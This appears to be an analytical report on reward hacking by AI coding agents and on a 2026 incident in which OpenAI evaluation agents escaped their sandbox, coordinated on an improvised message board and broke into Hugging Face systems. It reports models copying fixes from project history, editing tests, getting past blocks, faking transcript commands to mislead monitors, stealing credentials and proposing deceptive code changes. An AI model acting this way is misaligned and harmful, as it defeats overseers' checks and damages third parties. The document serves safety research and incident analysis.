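Opus 4.8 turned about half of its failures into passes, compared with one in a hundred for Opus 4.6. It may have been more inclined to look for existing fixes or better at finding them, but these scores don't distinguish between the two. Some of the gain may have come from legitimate sources, such as web documentation. Jain adds that models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping, so the size of the gap depends on the prompt as well as the model.

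### Closing the loophole

The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcut. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains why training environments have so many shortcuts. Developers usually build an environment by copying a project's whole repository and resetting it to a point before a bug was fixed. The task looks like an ordinary bug fix, but the later fix may still be in the project's history.

The agents in *Maco-RL* (2026) found answers in several such places during early training and evaluation. On one task, an agent used a history command to display the fix and then made the same change. On others, agents copied working code from a folder of previously built files or from a second copy of the source code. The researchers deleted all of these and restored the protected test files before scoring, so changes to the tests could not affect the result.

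Developers may first notice such a loophole because a score is too good. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run for its Laguna M.1 model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent. This would have put the model ahead of much larger ones, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't improved. Poolside found the main exploit easy to fix. Deleting files from the environment would not prevent another hack on its list, scraping reference solutions from the web.

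Models may also look for a way around a closed loophole, as Arbital's argument about blocked strategies predicts. Rogero describes an example from *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, their agents tried other commands to get past the block. The report also compares training with and without a blocker for reward hacks, and Rogero cites the comparison as some evidence that successful hacks in training strengthen the tendency to hack. If so, closing a loophole during training helps beyond that one environment, because the model gets less practice at hacking.

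Developers also have to close the same loophole separately in each environment. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later fixes from the history in their own copies of the tasks, but Cursor was using older copies. Cursor's auditor found that Opus 4.8 searched the history for the fix in 9 percent of attempts.

Barriers to cheating also work better on some developers' models than on others. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Read-only tests don't prevent tricks such as special-casing the test inputs or redefining "equal" so that a comparison always comes out true. Hiding the tests completely cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

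### Telling models not to cheat

Giving a model instructions takes less work than rebuilding an environment. METR found that instructions had little effect on o3, while Kouremetis and colleagues found that a detailed prohibition cut cheating considerably. Zhong and colleagues found both weak and strong effects in one study.

The loosest prompt instructed the model to write a function and pass all the tests. The strictest instructed it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape the code around the tests. On single-file tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under a looser prompt to 1 percent under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. On the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. A developer who had tested the strict prompt only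 on the single-file tasks would have thought it almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating.

Giving the models an acceptable way to stop worked better. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on those harder tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option reduced Opus 4.1's cheating much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having to keep submitting answers to an impossible task. Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent, which fits this explanation.

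### When hacking leads to worse behaviour

A hack can also affect what a model does on other tasks. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. For example, models that learned to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

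Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic applies to its released models, instead of fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. The models reasoned privately before each answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before grading. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, which similarly found that models that learn to cheat in training go on to more serious misbehaviour.

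MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with RLHF. This removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only conversation would have concluded that the repair had worked and missed the misbehaviour in agentic work, where sabotage could do the most harm.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in *Conditional misalignment* with small fine-tuning experiments. In one, they fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, as might happen when bad examples slip into a large training set. They asked the models simple questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted hostile or dangerous answers. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave such answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the models were also told to format their answers as Python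 code, the rate was 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

They also tried repairing a model after the harmful training, which is closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues did with RLHF. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The bad answers almost disappeared from the ordinary test. When they asked for Python formatting, 0.41 percent of answers were bad, about ten times the rate on the ordinary test. But that is only about ten of roughly 2,400 answers, and most of them came from two of the eight questions, so it is much weaker evidence of a hidden problem than the result for mixed data.

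### Allowing the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied it to code that passes only the given tests. Adding a request for such code to the training prompts kept the model from learning to write it unasked. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training worked better as inoculation.

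One explanation is that a model that already hacks when asked needs to change very little to match the training examples. Without the request, the same examples would push it towards hacking for ordinary users. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes an explicit request for the model to hack whenever it can, on the grounds that this would help the researchers understand their environments. It also includes an opposite instruction, with a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

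MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour. It worked better than RLHF, and developers could still see which tasks had loopholes because the model could hack openly in training. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why the method works and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several.

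A fix can also leave misbehaviour that returns in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model generally behaved well without that instruction, but some harmless instructions, such as one to be a truth-seeking AI, brought back the misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

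In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with many harmless examples. When a question used the format of those examples, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers. They then tried inoculation, repeating the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role play. When the instruction was absent from later questions, the rate fell to 1 percent or less in seven of the ten training runs. Restoring the instruction raised it to almost 100 percent, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona.

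These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, and in most of them another model had written the answers. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, so Dubiński and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, it then gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. It gave no misaligned answers when the prompt was replaced with a harmless variant or one with the opposite meaning. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. The weakness may be smaller in Anthropic's kind of training, though it is probably not absent.

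Researchers have started looking for better ways to find and remove these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Comparing internal states predicted this better than comparing wording, so evaluators who search only for similarly worded prompts will miss some triggers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

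*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to a stage before the final training. The researchers then trained models on risky advice. On questions like those in the training, an inoculated model gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model without inoculation. On other questions, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. The protection extended to risky advice even when the inoculation had targeted other kinds of misbehaviour, such as an AI acting against its developers. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on questions like those in the training and about equally well on others.

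### What the results say about a shared mechanism

Closing loopholes carried over best from one model to another, but it reveals little about how the models work internally. Removing a file stops a model from copying it, whether the model copies from habit or has worked out how the grader scores it. The leaks do show that Opus 4.8, Composer 2.5 and the agents in *Maco-RL* all searched projects' histories for bug fixes. Similar incentives led models from different developers to the same trick, which supports a shared mechanism only in the broad sense that they all exploited a faulty proxy.

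We learn more about the finer levels from the training remedies, because they change the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced sabotage and deception by changing how the training prompt described the hack, while still allowing it. Under the rule based on interventions, hacking and sabotage were connected in their model, but developers could weaken the connection without stopping the hacking. The connection apparently depended on what the model learned from being rewarded for a forbidden act, since the same hack led to less sabotage and deception when it was permitted. Sycophancy and tampering were also only partly linked in Denison and colleagues' experiment, where training away sycophancy reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

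The RLHF result suggests that chat models can be poor stand-ins for agents. One model kept misbehaving on complex tasks after its conversation had improved, so the fix did not carry over even within that model. A fix for a chat model's flattery could fail in a coding agent for the same reason, even if both failures began with the same process. Developers would have to test the fixed model on agentic work, using prompts that resemble its training.

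On this evidence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing was a good warning that later models might cheat, but it gave little indication of how. Its first successors cheated less on the same coding tasks, but Opus 4.6 sought out a grading rubric and Opus 4.8 copied fixes from the web. A developer who had recorded the early failure as "writes expected values into code" would have been looking for the wrong behavior by 2026. The broader description "takes the answer from wherever it can find it" would have given them a reason to restrict web access and delete the project history before testing the next model.

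## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 judged by the four criteria

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though their web access was restricted. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove success, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret string stored on the target. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet.

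According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began to escape on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on those systems, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

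### How a test turned into an attack

Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were not solved by any model. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the internal store where all the agents got their software packages, and it asked for help there. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board.

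In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents had a method for producing any task's flag within four hours. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort.

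Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60 percent, while roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. The motives also overlap, since another agent's transcript might show both how to solve a task and how the scorer had treated the attempt. Earlier reports gave only the simpler motive of finding solutions. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes them as looking for solutions online.

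### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The agents had been misusing the package store since the spring. The dates below come from OpenAI, because the outside investigation covered almost nothing before 7 July.

| Date | What agents did | Who noticed at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first stray file to the store | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the store during an impossible training task | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
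| 12–13 May | Left notes asking for a missing file, which other agents found and answered with notes of their own | No one, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store; others used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | No action reported |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store during an ExploitGym run | Responders, after a security alert | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
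| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Responders, who found the administrator access | Rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym runs | | Allowed cyber evaluations to resume |

Rogero, summarising OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, writes that the company "remained ignorant" of all this until the crash. OpenAI's technical report contradicts him, since one team had seen the message board in late May and responders in June. His description does fit the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI says even in early July they did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

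Rogero also writes that OpenAI fixed the flaws but "proceeded with training". According to OpenAI's report, cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and all training on the research model ended on 25 July. That suggests training did continue, though perhaps no one weighed whether it should.

### Behaviour

Most of the behaviour in the intrusion had occurred before. GPT-5.6 Sol had already used exploits to learn about hidden tests in June. Agents had reached the internet through the same store in May, and others had used exposed Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI found no evidence that this credential use was connected to the July incident. If the two were unrelated, they are better evidence of a general tendency than if they were connected, because models reached Hugging Face twice independently.

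The main argument for novelty is that the agents broke into another company's production systems. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The claim depends heavily on the word "collective", because individual Claude models had also broken into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model did so in misconfigured evaluations as early as April. Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

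How closely the Claude incidents match the Hugging Face intrusion depends on what the models understood. A model in a misconfigured test could attack a real company while believing it was part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents did not make that mistake. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

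The differences matter less for preventing another case. Cutting every route out of the sandbox would have stopped the agents in May and in July, and presumably the Claude models too. These incidents belong together by the test of whether one precaution covers them all.

### Mechanism

OpenAI traces the attack to habits that training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the stored original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, although the site had no option for setting it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

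OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from the training runs and found that cheating and this kind of probing had both become more common as training went on. Anthropic's August research on models that learn to cheat in training is consistent with this. On this evidence, the mechanism is old and training made it stronger. The outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose, so nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's explanation.

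The agents' behaviour also shows that habit was only part of the cause. An agent that had only learned to submit any matching string would have submitted the flag on the first evening, but these agents held it back because of a belief about the scorer. Højmark and colleagues had to plant beliefs about a grader to test whether o3 would act on them, whereas the ExploitGym agents picked up a false belief from a published paper and hundreds of them acted on it for days.

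OpenAI later tested whether better instructions would have helped, in experiments it describes as preliminary. When the models ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers use, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Clear prohibitions also reduced ordinary cheating in Kouremetis and colleagues' study, so the two failures have something in common under the rule based on interventions. The connection is weak, though, because an instruction to stay within bounds should reduce many kinds of misbehaviour.

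If the agents were pursuing a passing score, a shared mechanism does not explain why some of them gave up their own chance of one to help the others.

### Prediction

Earlier theory had predicted most of this. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to pass messages through the same store and another way onto the internet, as Arbital's argument about blocked strategies would suggest. Amodei and colleagues had expected more reward hacking on longer tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the message board.

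OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But impossible tasks are not rare, and OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every problem in training runs of this size can be solved as intended. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent. Only the messages were unusual, and agents had been exchanging them since May.

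The theories were less accurate about whom the agents would deceive. Cotra's hypothetical Alex deceives the people who supervise it. The ExploitGym agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, and they discussed it openly in their chains of thought. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. The agents' focus on the scorer may be reassuring about their aims, but it did not reduce the damage to Hugging Face.

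### Detection

Old tools detected the precursors. An ordinary security alert led responders to the message board in June, and the crash in July would have been hard to miss. OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but they mainly covered its staff's use of coding agents, not research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim benefits from hindsight, because the company has since expanded its monitoring and now knows what to look for. Even so, the agents' reasoning was explicit enough that a monitor reading it would probably have caught something.

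By this criterion, the failure was old. It still went unnoticed for a week after it began. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

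The case for calling the failure new rests on two developments that make monitoring harder. First, agents learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests, but if agents did this on a larger scale, a monitor that reads only actions would be relying on false records. The agents made no comparable effort to hide their reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor could still have detected their plans. The second development, Astra's less revealing chain of thought, would weaken that protection.

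The other difficulty is the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, roughly $300 per transcript, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

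### Coordination among agents

The agents' coordination is the best candidate for something new. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received work that originated with it. Agents also agreed on ways to claim a job, halt shared work or veto a plan. After one agent mistakenly impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

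These arrangements often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. But the agents also learned things that none of them could have learned alone. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could watch its own work being scored. Some therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

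This looks like altruism, and some agents used that word, though they often gave up little. Agents that had seen a reverse-engineered flag believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and others used this to recruit them for risky experiments. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed spying on the scorer removed its device minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit. Agents seem to have cared about both their own scores and the group, and they gave more to the group when they had little left to lose.

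Coordination had precursors too. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found that agents sometimes improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off during training. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply, so a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed the increase. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Judged by behaviour and mechanism, coordination was therefore a stronger form of an earlier failure.

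What changed suddenly was how much the group could do. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack required no more hacking skill than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. A simple calculation shows how a group can succeed where its members fail. Suppose an attack needs four separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making any one of them. An agent on its own needs all four, so its chance is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If N agents share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance is

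(1 − 0.99ᴺ)⁴

which grows very quickly with N.

| Agents sharing discoveries | Chance that the group has all four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001% |
| 50 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 56% |
| 700 | 99.6% |

If 700 agents worked separately, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about one in 140,000. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would almost certainly conclude that the model could not carry out the attack, even though the same agents, running the same model, almost certainly could if they shared a message board.

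Real agents are less effective than this, because copies of one model share blind spots, and the ExploitGym agents duplicated work and interfered with one another. But the calculation shows why testing single agents may not reveal the danger from a group. Developers also need to test groups of agents, including agents that are supposed to be unable to communicate.

### Which condition failed

OpenAI met the first of the four conditions for a usable warning (notice, reading, remedy and time). One team saw the message board in May, more than six weeks before the attack, and responders saw it in June, two weeks before the attack.

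The responders misinterpreted what they had seen. In June they knew that agents were using the store to talk to each other and to move through the network, and on-call staff still let the run continue. In July they found that agents had gained administrator access. They treated this as a flaw in the store, which they repaired and reported to the manufacturer. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI has since concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, though at the time it acted only on the security problem.

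The remedy failed because OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used but left them with the same impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the motive. It would also have made ExploitGym less useful, because evaluators want hard tasks that a stronger model might be the first to solve, and nobody can be certain which of the 198 are impossible.

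The six days between the discovery of the administrator access on 5 July and the breach on 11 July were too few to retrain a model but enough to keep an evaluation switched off, so lack of time was not the main problem. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the benchmark within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Under its new plan, unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the signs that should trigger escalation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule should reduce the harm from misreading a warning, since staff no longer have to understand it before they act. But when serious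 misbehaviour is rare, most alerts will be false, and the rule may be hard to keep if it often halts harmless research.

Companies can also fail to learn from one another. Claude models had been breaking into real organisations since April, but Anthropic did not disclose this until more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Investigators doing this in June would have had to ask why the agents wanted to leave the sandbox.

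The incident also shows that a failure can pass from one model to another without training. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. To prevent this, developers would have had to remove the keys and code as well as correct the earlier model, though they usually assume that a corrected model's successor starts afresh.
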